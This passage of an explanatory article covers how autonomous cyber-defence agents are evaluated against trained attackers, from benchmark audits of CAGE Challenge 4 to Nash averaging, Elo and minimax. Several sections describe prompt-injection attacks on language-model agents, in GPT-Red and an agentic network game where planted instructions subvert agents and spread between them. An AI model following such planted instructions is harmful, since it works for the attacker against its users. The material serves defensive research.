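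The two goals were still closely aligned. The correlation between Trident's reward and blue's score was between −0.87 and −0.94 for the CAGE 4 defenders. On Cyberwheel, both scores initially rose together during training, because red earned points for each attack on a decoy and blue earned points for the deception. Masukawa and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty for attacking decoys.

Masukawa and colleagues measured the damage in blue's own points, so the lower limit is valid whatever reward red trained on. The training reward affects only how close red gets to the worst case. The zero-sum reward, which is the exact negative of blue's score, may be a poor choice because red has to complete a long series of steps before blue loses many points, so it gets little feedback early on.

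Potteiger and colleagues, for example, first trained an attacker against CardiffUni using the negative of blue's score as its reward, without the penalty for Restore. It achieved an Impact in only 3 per cent of time steps on the original network. When they instead rewarded progress through the stages of an attack, the figure rose to 65 per cent. Also giving the attacker information about its current stage made little difference here, with the figure reaching 66 per cent.

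The zero-sum reward worked better in *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which compares two designs for a red agent. Each design has a planner that sets goals and an executor that carries them out. Both parts learn by reinforcement in one design and are language models with no training on the task in the other. In CAGE 4, the learning attacker's reward is the negative of the frozen defender's, and each executor gets credit for losses in its own part of the network. Cyberwheel has no matching defender reward, so red earns points for progress there, as in Trident.

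The defender in CAGE 4 was H-MARL Expert, the released agent that appears as HMARL3 in Trident's results. On Cyberwheel, the defenders were hierarchical agents trained by reinforcement learning. An attack succeeded if red disrupted at least one host during the episode. These are the best success rates for each design, over 200 episodes:

| Network | Learning attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
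| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts | 0.0% | 55.0% |

A tester who used only the learning attacker would have given the defender of the largest network a perfect score. That attacker found and compromised hosts there but gained root in at most 3.5 per cent of episodes. The best language-model attacker, already trained on security texts, gained root in 91 per cent. In CAGE 4, the same model gained root in 96 per cent of episodes but rarely used it to disrupt anything.

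These success rates can't be converted into exploitability, because they count an episode with one disrupted host the same as an episode with many, and the study doesn't report blue's average loss. The study also has no scripted attacker for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the learning attacker gained from training against this particular defender. And an attacker rewarded with the negative of blue's score gets no reward for causing harm that the score leaves out.

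A failed attack can make a defender look stronger than it is. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, also trained attackers against H-MARL Expert. Their pure reinforcement-learning attacker compromised no hosts beyond its starting point in 200 episodes, because it had learned to do almost nothing but scan the network. An attacker that used the same learning method but got its goals from a language model compromised at least one host in all 200. The designers had built the reward for this combined system and did not adjust it for the learner on its own. Both attackers faced the same defender, so the first attacker failed because it was weak.

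### Does retraining help?

Once a trained attacker has found a weakness, the natural next step is to train blue against that attacker. Potteiger and colleagues tried this with KEEP after giving red two new abilities. Red could flood hosts with traffic, and its exploits had a 10 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. The attacker trained with them lowered KEEP's score to −894 and achieved an Impact in 63 per cent of time steps.

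They then retrained KEEP against a mixture of this attacker, B-line and Meander. Its score against the new attacker improved to −39.7, with no Impacts. It did slightly worse against the other two, losing 21.2 points to B-line, up from 14.9, and 18.8 to Meander, up from 16.8. In a version where red had only the stealthier exploits, the retrained defender still allowed an Impact in 8 per cent of time steps.

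This is good evidence that blue can learn to stop a particular attack, but much weaker evidence about the retrained defender's worst case, because the test used the same attackers as the retraining. Potteiger and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, so they completed one round of the double-oracle loop for each side without checking whether red had a new best response.

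Retraining can make the worst case worse. In the two-host game, a defender that always covers A has a worst-case loss of 1, and an attacker trained against it attacks B. If blue retrains against that attacker alone, it learns to cover B every time, and its worst-case loss rises to 3. If it retrains against an even mixture of the new attacker and the old script that always attacks A, it keeps covering A, and its worst-case loss stays at 1. The double-oracle loop avoids both outcomes because it mixes over blue's old and new policies, which simply adding the latest attacker to a training set doesn't do.

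Attempts to repair Go programs had similar trouble. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions built by hand to include the known weakness, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Many of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples but still had the underlying weakness.

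### Language models as defenders

There is less evidence of this kind about language models that defend networks. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah cite *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, in which teams made up entirely of language models averaged −2,547 on CAGE 4 and teams of reinforcement-learning agents averaged −493. According to Rice and colleagues, that study used two episodes against five attackers. It tested untrained language models against a few given attackers, so it doesn't show how much lower an attacker trained against them could push their score.

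Sayed and colleagues' honeypot experiments came closer to measuring the true worst case, because their networks were small enough that red's best response could be calculated exactly. That isn't possible on CAGE 4, so a tester has to train the attacker.

OpenAI has trained attackers against language models on a much larger scale, though for a different threat. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while doing another job. This matters for network defence because a language-model defender reads logs and files that red may be able to write.

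GPT-Red trains one attacker against a varied group of defenders that learn at the same time. Using several defenders discourages the attacker from relying on the quirks of one model. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a defender can't win by refusing to do anything. The attacker may change only a limited part of what the defender sees, such as one search result, and gets no reward for an attack that breaks this rule.

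This training improved the defenders' resistance to prompt injections outside the training set, which is stronger evidence than Potteiger and colleagues' test against a familiar attacker. The finished attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 as the company's most robust model against prompt injection so far, but say that robustness "remains far from solved".

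## What a red-versus-blue score measures and how to rank agents

A tester with several attackers and several defenders can run each attacker against each defender and record the results in a match table, with a row for each red agent, a column for each blue agent, and blue's average loss in each cell. This table resembles the payoff table of the two-host game, except that the strategies are whole agents and the entries come from a simulator. Trident's results are not quite a match table, because each defender faced an attacker trained only against that defender.

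A small example has two defenders, X and Y, and two attackers:

| | Blue X | Blue Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted red | 1 | 4 |
| Adapted red | 9 | 4 |

### Three rankings from one table

The simplest ranking uses the average loss. X averages 5 and Y averages 4, so Y ranks first. If someone adds a second copy of the script, perhaps under a new name, X's average falls to (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.7, while Y's stays at 4. X then ranks first, even though neither defender has changed and red has no new attack.

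An average makes sense if attackers appear in the table in the same proportions as the defender will meet them in use. Benchmark designers rarely know those proportions. In CAGE Challenge 2, Wolk and colleagues write, an agent's final score was the sum of its rewards over three red scripts and three episode lengths. One script never attacked, and Kiely and colleagues explain that it tested whether blue could recognise the absence of a threat. That is worth testing, but a third of the conditions in the total therefore had no attacker.

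Ranking by worst-case loss puts Y first, with 4 against 9 for X, and adding copies of the script doesn't change this. But the ranking uses only one cell per defender, and the largest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. It also judges each defender separately. In the two-host game, always covering B has the higher worst-case loss of the two plans, but an owner who can switch between them at random needs both to reduce the loss to 3/4.

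In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed a third method, Nash averaging, which takes its weights from the equilibrium of a game in which blue picks a defender from the table and red picks an attacker. Each defender's rating is its average loss against red's equilibrium mixture. In the example, let *a* be the probability that red picks the adapted attacker. X then loses 1 + 8*a* and Y loses 4. In equilibrium blue always picks Y, and red can use any *a* from 3/8 upwards, because below 3/8 blue would switch to X. Adding copies of the script only lets red divide the script's weight among them, so blue still always picks Y and X never gets a better rating than Y.

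Copies can still change the size of Y's lead, because red has many equilibrium mixtures here. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. With one script, that gives *a* = 1/2 and a loss of 5 for X. With two copies, an even split would put *a* at 1/3, which is too low for an equilibrium. The highest-entropy equilibrium instead has *a* = 3/8, and X ties with Y at 4. Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies don't affect the ratings. Their proof shows that dividing an agent's weight among its copies gives another equilibrium, but not that this equilibrium has the highest entropy. The problem doesn't arise if red's equilibrium mixture is unique.

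*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a selection rule that exact copies do not affect. It also tests near-copies, which are more likely in practice. The equilibrium rankings of language models stayed fairly stable even with 1,000 nearly redundant prompts in the data, while ordinary ratings became steadily more skewed.

### Cycles

The ordinary ratings in that comparison were Elo ratings, which began in chess. Elo gives each player *i* one number, *r*ᵢ, and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability

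1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

Elo predicts a match only from the difference between the two players' ratings, so a player expected to beat a strong opponent is also expected to beat a weaker one. But suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds in every match, so the ratings don't show the cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70 per cent of games, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. With two extra numbers per program to represent cyclic strengths, the ratings predicted all three favourites correctly.

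Elo ratings also change when copies of an agent are added to the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. Adding a second copy of C moves B's rating from 0 to 63 and A's from 0 to −63, because B beats C and A loses to it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem without a cycle, in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63 per cent of the time.

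This matters for training as well as testing. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train populations of attackers that hide weaknesses in code and defenders that review it. Every 50 rounds, they replace the least fit agent. An agent's fitness is its average Elo result plus a bonus for being different from its peers. The bonus should discourage near-copies, which could otherwise distort the Elo results. To measure progress, they test against an outside attacker and against opponents from earlier in training. They don't use the defenders' training reward for this because it keeps rising when the attackers stop improving.

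Two defenders never play each other in a red-versus-blue table, so any cycle must include both attackers and defenders. The two-host game has such a cycle, because one side always gains by switching hosts. A tester can check for cycles by giving each agent a single rating and seeing how well the ratings predict the scores in the table.

In the example with X and Y, the overall average loss is 4.5. X loses half a point more than average and Y half a point less, while the script does 2 points less damage than average and the adapted attacker 2 points more. Adding these differences to the overall average predicts that X loses 3 to the script and 7 to the adapted attacker, but it loses 1 and 9. The predictions for Y are 2 and 6, but it loses 4 to both. Every prediction is wrong by 2 points, twice the gap between the two defenders' averages, so knowing which attacker a defender faces matters more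 here than knowing its average.

### Objections to equilibrium weights

Lanctot and colleagues tried Nash averaging on eight game-playing agents and 54 Atari games. On the raw scores, the equilibrium would have put all its weight on a skiing game because its scores are huge negative numbers. With rescaled scores, the equilibrium put weight on only four of the 54 games and left four agents tied for first. Adding a human player and an agent that moved at random changed three of the four games, and the human replaced one of the agents in the tie.

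Some of these concerns matter less for network defence. An attacker looks for the attack that does the most harm, whereas nobody picks Atari games to hurt a particular agent, so it is reasonable here to ignore attackers that red would never choose. Scores from a single benchmark also share one scale. If a table mixed CAGE Challenge 4 with Cyberwheel, the tester would have to rescale the scores, and the ranking could depend on the method.

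It is harder to dismiss the objection that the ranking depends on which agents are in the table. A new defender can change which attackers red prefers, and so change the order of two older defenders. Small errors in the scores can also change the order. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium from a nearly even split between two agents to a single agent. The quality of the mixture is more stable than its weights. If every entry in the table is within *ε* of its true value, neither side can gain more than 2*ε* by switching from the computed equilibrium to another strategy in the table.

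Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that the method's results depend on the quality of its data and that it does not let the user choose the weights. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), earlier extensions of the method to games that are not zero-sum no longer guarantee that adding copies leaves the ratings unchanged. This matters if red has its own reward rather than the negative of blue's.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to rank the agents on each task and combine the rankings with a voting rule, so scores from different tasks need no common scale. Under some of their rules, adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the result. Adding copies of a task can, by design, so that the evaluator can give important tasks more weight. This is a poor fit for the example here, because X ranks first against the script and Y ranks first against the adapted attacker, so a second copy of the script gives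 X a majority. Voting also discards the size of the difference between the agents, even though X loses 9 against the adapted attacker and Y loses 4.

For an owner who will deploy one frozen defender, the most relevant number is that defender's worst score against any attacker in the table. Equilibrium weights are more useful for deciding which agents to keep in a training pool, or when the owner can switch between defenders at random. Both measures cover only the attackers in the table, and most published scores for the leading benchmark come from tests against one attacker.

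### CAGE Challenge 4

The TTCP CAGE working group released CAGE Challenge 4 in February 2024 to test how well teams of learning agents can defend an enterprise network, according to *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues. Five blue agents share the defence over 500 steps. Simulated users on every host do local work or try to reach services elsewhere, according to the official documentation, *cage challenge 4*. Missions in one part of the network have high priority in the second phase of the episode, and missions in another part have high priority in the third.

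Blue loses points when users lose work or can't reach a service, and when red completes an Impact. A blue team that does nothing scores about −6,593. The scripted attacker tracks a state for each host, such as "known", "scanned" or "root", and picks its next action using fixed probabilities for that state. For example, if it has root on a host but hasn't searched the surrounding subnet, it searches it half the time, attempts an Impact a quarter of the time, and degrades the host's services a quarter of the time. It chooses hosts at random.

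Rice and colleagues audited the benchmark using KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders whose developers released working code and trained policies. These are the field's reference defenders because other researchers can run them. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, and none of the four teams above it released a policy. These are the main results, over 100 episodes each:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
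|---|---|---|
| Score against the standard script | −187 | −136 |
| Score against the high-impact attacker | −1,116 | −843 |
| Points charged for Restore, standard script | 77 | 37 |
| Share of the loss against the standard script | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score with the busy check switched off | −287 | −282 |

### One attacker, one row

The high-impact attacker, which Rice and colleagues call Wrecker, uses the same actions as the script but with different probabilities. It is more likely to choose an exploit or try to gain root, and it keeps returning to hosts it already controls. In the state described above, it attempts an Impact 55 per cent of the time, degrades services 40 per cent and searches 5 per cent. Both defenders lost about six times as much to this hand-adjusted script as to the original.

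H-MARL Expert still ranked above the other defender. But the leaderboard and two of the published tables that rank defenders used only the standard script, so they provide no evidence about whether their rankings would hold too. An owner also can't tell from the scores how much damage to expect from an attacker that concentrates on causing harm.

Adding more scripted attackers doesn't necessarily help. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from the Trident project, and seven of them did less damage than the standard script. Six are variants of two designs, and KEEP scored between −98 and −105 against all three variants of the first. KEEP's average over all ten attackers is about −234, close to its score against the standard script, although it lost 1,116 points against one of the ten. A benchmark that ranked defenders by this average would mostly measure how well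 they handle weak attackers.

### Random draws

KEEP's policy gives a probability for each action and draws one at random. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network and its users but not for the policy, so running the same command twice gives different scores. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios to separate the two sources of variation. The standard deviation between runs of the same scenario was 59.4 points, while the standard deviation between scenarios was only 21.0. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own draws, including their knock-on effects on the rest of the simulation, is therefore

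59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) ≈ 88.9%

The score is still useful, because averaging over more episodes reduces the noise. But a 100-episode average has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9. That is precise enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert, which are 51 points apart, but not the first two teams on the leaderboard, which are 4.65 points apart, if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's. Giving every defender the same scenarios helps little, because the scenarios account for so little of the variance.

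Whether a policy samples its actions or always takes the most likely one affects the score even more than the seed does. KEEP scored −187 when it sampled and −552 when it always took its most likely action. The attacker is a fixed script that can't learn to exploit a predictable defender, so the minimax theorem's reason for mixing doesn't explain the drop. The deterministic version may do worse because it gets stuck repeating actions that don't work. Anyone publishing a score needs to say which version produced it.

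Comparing training methods requires training several policies with each method, not just testing one policy repeatedly. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points after repairing faults in its training code, and the resulting policies averaged −317, −219 and −190. The released policy averages −191. If a new method beats one trained copy of KEEP by 50 points, the difference may only reflect a poor training run for that copy.

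### The charge for restoring hosts

Each Restore lowers the defender's score by one point, a penalty that the README's reward tables omit. KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, so the penalty accounts for about 40 points of H-MARL Expert's 51-point lead. Without it, the lead would be about 11 points, and an owner who didn't mind restoring machines would have much less reason to prefer H-MARL Expert.

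The one-point penalty for Restore can change a score when nothing changes on the network. A Restore takes five steps, and the simulator ignores any new action for an agent that is still busy. If the ignored action is another Restore, the simulator deducts the point anyway. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before acting. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its agents carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes, but its score dropped from −136 to −282. With both checks off, the two defenders' scores are less than 5 points apart.

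The observations described in the challenge's documentation don't include the busy signal. A newcomer who follows the documentation has to track how long each action takes or risk losing points for Restores that never happen, while both reference defenders read the signal directly. Part of the difference in score between a new defender and KEEP could therefore come from how their developers connected them to the simulator. The penalty matters less against Wrecker, where it makes up 6.6 per cent of KEEP's loss, because the attack does much more damage.

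### What published comparisons leave out

Rice and colleagues examined the leaderboard and four papers from 2026 that make comparisons with a reference defender. They checked whether a reader could tell which trained policy produced a score, how the researchers sampled that policy, what they counted, and which attacker the policy faced. None of the five sources gave all of this information.

The gaps affect the conclusions. HC-MARL, a hierarchical team of defenders, used seven low-level agents instead of the standard scenario's five, and its paper compared it with a weaker version of H-MARL. The paper also reports about 230 Restores per episode in one table and a total loss of 146 points in another. The penalty for those Restores alone would exceed 146 points, so either the reported score omits it or the defenders restored far less often in the scored runs.

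The ACDZero paper reports that 71 per cent of recovery actions by its defender, which searches ahead through possible actions, were correct, compared with 61 per cent for KEEP, but it doesn't define "correct". Rice and colleagues found that 45.6 per cent of KEEP's Restores were correct if "correct" meant that the host was compromised just beforehand, and 71.6 per cent if it meant only that there had been an alert since the last clean-up. Changing the definition therefore moves KEEP's figure by 26 percentage points, more than the 10-point difference between the two defenders.

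The study by Shaikh and colleagues did better than the others in clearly defining a successful attack and recomputing its results from its own records. But it didn't identify the exact H-MARL policy or report how it sampled actions.

Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose five things:

1. The exact policy and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
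2. How the policy chose actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes, and what any reported spread measures.
3. What the score counts, on which scenario, and, for a precision figure, what makes an action correct.
4. Which attacker the defender faced, as a limit on every claim based on the score.
5. Whether action counts include ignored actions, how many Restores the defender sent and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

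Most papers could follow the list in a paragraph, and doing so would have exposed the problems with HC-MARL and ACDZero. The benchmark also needs repairs. For instance, the evaluation script adds up the rewards that each team's code passes to it, so a faulty or dishonest submission could change its own score. Rice and colleagues want the script to record the simulator's reward, the actions and the true state of the network at every step, so that other researchers can recalculate a score without relying on the team that submitted it.

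## Three ways the minimax equality breaks: different values, missing randomness and divided teams

In CAGE Challenge 4, five blue agents defend together, but each chooses its own actions. Some testers make a trained defender always take its most likely action, and some train red on a reward that isn't the negative of blue's reward. The minimax theorem requires two players with opposed payoffs who are free to randomise, so it doesn't cover any of these set-ups as they stand, though some of the problems are easy to fix.

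### Costs that only one side pays

Some differences between blue's loss and red's gain are harmless. Suppose that covering host A in the two-host game costs blue 0.4, perhaps because monitoring slows the machine down, and that red gains nothing from this. The game is no longer zero-sum. But a modeller can add 0.4 to red's payoff whenever blue covers A. Red then gets the extra 0.4 whichever host it attacks, so it has no reason to change its choice. The new game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria as the original:

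| | Blue covers A | Blue covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks A | 0.4 | 3 |
| Red attacks B | 1.4 | 0 |

Blue still covers A three times in four, but its average loss rises from 0.75 to 1.05. The extra 0.3 is what it spends on covering A. Red now attacks A 35 per cent of the time instead of 25, which keeps blue willing to mix.

Red's own costs, such as the price of an exploit, work the same way if the modeller subtracts them from blue's loss. The equilibria again stay the same, but the value of the new game limits only blue's loss minus red's spending, so blue's loss can exceed that value by as much as red spent.

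In Lanier and Vorobeychik's CyGym, the action costs fit this pattern, but the value of the work that blue's devices complete does not. Red's attacks and blue's resets can both interrupt the work, so its value depends on both sides and the modeller can't move it from one payoff to the other.

Even penalties for blue's actions are harmless only if their total is the same whatever red does. A fixed schedule of weekly scans meets this condition, but a policy that restores a machine after every alert does not, because red can set off alerts. Suppose red gains 2 from a quiet attack, or 1 from a noisy attack that also triggers three Restores, each with a one-point penalty for blue. A red agent rewarded only for its own gain attacks quietly. If the modeller makes the game zero-sum by adding blue's penalties to red's payoff, red attacks noisily and scores 4. The zero-sum version still gives a valid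 limit on blue's loss, but blue may train for false alarms that a real intruder has no reason to cause.

### Targets that matter more to one side

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial found the exact condition for a game to be zero-sum in disguise, as Korzhyk and colleagues explain. Write *a*ᵢⱼ and *b*ᵢⱼ for blue's and red's payoffs when blue plays *i* and red plays *j*. The game is strategically zero-sum if and only if there are positive numbers *u* and *v* such that

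*ua*ᵢⱼ + *vb*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ

for every *i* and *j*, where *f*ᵢ depends only on blue's plan and *g*ⱼ only on red's. Fixed action costs are the case where *u* and *v* are both 1.

We can check this quickly using two-by-two tables, each formed from any two blue plans and any two red plans. In each table, we subtract the sum of one diagonal from the sum of the other, once for blue's payoffs and once for red's. The *f* and *g* terms cancel, so *u* times blue's difference plus *v* times red's must be zero, with the same *u* and *v* for every table.

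Korzhyk and colleagues give a security game that fails the test. Blue can cover one of three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's payoff, covered / uncovered | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Red's payoff, covered / uncovered | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

For targets 1 and 2, blue's difference is 3 and red's is −2. For targets 1 and 3, blue's is 4 and red's is again −2. No positive *u* and *v* satisfy both 3*u* = 2*v* and 4*u* = 2*v*.

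Blue therefore needs different mixtures to hold down red's payoff and to protect its own. To hold down red's payoff, blue covers each target with probability 1/3. To protect its own, blue must cover target 1 twice as often as target 2 and three times as often as target 3, which gives probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 for targets 1, 2 and 3.

| Blue's coverage | Blue's payoff if red attacks 1 / 2 / 3 | Red's best payoff |
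|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 / 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.82 |

The even mixture is blue's Nash strategy. At equilibrium, red attacks the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and blue averages 6/11, or about 0.55. The other mixture guarantees blue the same average against every attacker. The even mixture guarantees only 0.33, because it leaves red indifferent between the targets, and red may attack target 1 every time.

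Blue can do better than either if it commits first and knows red's payoffs. If blue covers target 3 slightly less than the others, red strictly prefers target 3 and blue gets almost 1. But an attacker who values target 1 a little more than the model assumes will attack it instead, and blue will get about 0.33. An owner with only a rough idea of what attackers want should therefore prefer the secure mixture. In training, this means rewarding red with the negative of blue's score, even if no real intruder has that aim.

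Red's reward is also an unreliable measure of damage in these games. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, red can switch from a target that blue values highly to one that blue values less, and both sides are better off.

### A network of agents that red can subvert

Lanier and colleagues built different valuations into their Agentic Network Security Game, which extends CyGym to networks of language-model agents. Red attacks by planting instructions in something an agent reads, rather than by breaking into a machine. The agent then pursues red's goal. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to other agents that read its output.

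For each attack, red chooses an agent, how valuable a goal to plant, and one of two channels. Indirect prompt injection adds red's goal to the agent's legitimate task. The task still finishes, so the only trace the attack leaves depends on the goal's value. Malicious tool triggering redirects a tool call the agent was already making. It does more damage and blocks the legitimate output, but blue is more likely to detect it.

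Blue can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, cut its connections, or reset it. A reset restores normal behaviour, but it erases the agent's context and carries a penalty. Audits are noisy, though they are more likely to reveal a valuable goal than a less valuable one. Red can't see resets, so it has to probe the agents to find out which ones are still working for it.

Red gains the value of the goals that subverted agents carry out, and blue loses the value of the work they corrupt. These two amounts can differ for the same goal. If an agent sends spam, red might gain 3 and blue lose 1, while if it copies customer records, red might gain 1 and blue lose 6. With several goals like these, the game fails Moulin and Vial's test, just as it does with the three targets.

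Lanier and colleagues measure exploitability in each side's own payoffs, so low exploitability means only that neither side can gain much by changing strategy. A red agent that switched from spam to customer records might reduce its own payoff slightly and blue's much more. To find blue's worst case, a tester would have to train another red agent on the negative of blue's payoff.

### Policies that cannot mix

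A network that gives one fixed action for each observation is a pure strategy, so in the two-host game it can do no better than always covering A. A network that outputs probabilities can play the minimax mixture, but only if the tester samples from them. If the tester always takes the most likely action instead, the network always covers A.

Training causes a further problem because it adjusts a neural network's weights rather than its probabilities directly. The minimax theorem relies on blue's loss being linear in its mixture, so that a half-and-half mixture of two plans has the average of their losses. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour. Blue's loss is therefore not linear in the weights, and the order of play can matter.

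Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use a simple function to show that a stable pair may not exist. Blue chooses a number *x*, red chooses a number *y*, and blue loses sin(*x* + *y*). If blue chooses first, red can always pick a *y* that makes blue lose 1, but if red chooses first, blue can always pick an *x* that brings the loss down to −1. The difference between min-max and max-min is therefore 2, the full range of the payoffs.

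Mixing closes the gap. If blue plays *x* = 0 half the time and *x* = π the other half, its average loss is 0 whatever red does, because the two losses are sin(*y*) and −sin(*y*). Red can hold blue to the same average by mixing in the same way, so the value of the game is 0. Always playing the average of blue's two numbers, *x* = π/2, would not have the same effect, because it loses 1 when red plays *y* = 0.

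For a frozen defender that plays a single set of weights, the relevant value is the one where blue chooses first. Jin and colleagues note that a best choice for the first player always exists if the payoff is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded, but that finding it is NP-hard in general. The usual training method alternates small improvements to each side, and it can cycle without settling. Under idealised settings, the points where it does settle are only local solutions, apart from degenerate cases. Local solutions account only for small changes to each side's weights, so a very different attack could still do far more damage.

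### Drawing from a pool

PSRO avoids this problem by drawing a policy from blue's pool for each episode. Blue's average loss is linear in the probabilities of drawing each policy, so the minimax theorem applies to the game between the two pools, however complicated the policies in them are.

A single network can play a mixed strategy if it gets a random number as an extra input. In the two-host game, a network could read a number between 0 and 1 and cover A whenever it is below 3/4. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) study this kind of network in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* because they consider mixing over all possible weights impractical. Their proof starts from an equilibrium between mixtures of networks, shows that mixtures of fairly few networks come close to it, and then builds a single larger network to reproduce each small mixture. In a large class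 of games, one network per player can therefore come as close as desired to an equilibrium between players of limited capacity.

This proves that suitable networks exist, but training may not find them. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) give conditions on the starting weights, training steps and network width under which training reaches a Nash equilibrium in a class of non-convex games. This is the first such result they know of, and it is for two-layer networks, so it offers little reassurance about a deeper network trained on a simulator.

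A pool also has to contain the right policies. Suppose the two-host game lasts two rounds, red learns after the first whether its attack worked, and blue's pool contains only "always cover A" and "always cover B". Red's first attack reveals which policy blue drew, and its second hits the uncovered host. With the 3-to-1 mixture, blue loses 0.75 in the first round and 1.5 in the second, for a total of 2.25. Blue does best with this pool by always covering A, for a total loss of 2.

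Blue could hold the total to 1.5 by making a new draw each round, or by adding the two policies that switch hosts between rounds and playing AA, AB, BA and BB with probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. A 500-step episode would need a huge number of such policies, so it makes more sense to fill the pool with policies that randomise at every step.

Measuring the mixture accurately also takes many episodes. Lanier and colleagues consider pools of 30 policies per side, with noise in each episode equal to a tenth of the payoff range. With four episodes per match-up, the statistical margin on exploitability is about half the payoff range. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 512 episodes per match-up, and the result still covers only the policies in the pools.

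### A team without a shared coin

Several blue agents can each randomise and still fail to play the mixture they need. Suppose red is hiding on host A or host B, and that evicting it takes two blue agents on the same host in the same step, one to isolate the machine and one to restore it. Neither agent can see red or the other agent. If they choose A independently with probabilities *x* and *y*, they succeed with probability

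*xy* if red is on A, and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if red is on B.

The product of these two numbers is *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/16. The smaller number is therefore at most 1/4, and the agents reach 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin.

If they toss one shared coin and both follow it, they succeed half the time wherever red hides. If red had to reveal its mixture first, they could also succeed at least half the time with separate choices, by both going to the host that red uses more. So without a shared coin, max-min is 1/4 and min-max is 1/2, although the payoffs are opposed and everyone can randomise. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) works through the same game with three players and three pennies.

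Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium for teams whose members must randomize independently. It is the set of mixed strategies, one for each member, that guarantees the team the highest expected payoff. According to Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, its value is unique and no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. Finding it is computationally hard. If the team can share its random choices, linear programming solves the game, but the table of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of agents.

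Other Nash equilibria can be much worse. If both blue agents always go to B and red always hides on A, the team never succeeds, but neither blue agent can do better by moving alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* that an equilibrium can be worth nothing to the team even with two teammates and two actions each. Blue agents that learn separately could get stuck this way, and a tester who checked them one at a time would find that each was already playing a best response. To detect the problem, the tester has to check whether the team could do better if several agents changed together.

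Basilico and colleagues also measure how much a team loses when its members randomize separately. They divide the payoff the team can guarantee with coordinated choices by the payoff it can guarantee without them. With *n* players, including red, and *m* actions each, this ratio is at most *m*ⁿ⁻², and some games reach it. For example, suppose red hides on one of two hosts, and five blue agents must all choose that host to evict it. They can guarantee success with probability 1/2 if they share a coin flip, but only 1/32 if they randomize separately, a ratio of 16.

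### How much a network defence could lose

That example is extreme for a network like the one in CAGE Challenge 4, where a single agent can restore a machine. A more likely problem is that two agents do the same job and leave another undone. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues study this problem in physical security, where the Coast Guard and several police departments schedule separate boat patrols in the port of New York.

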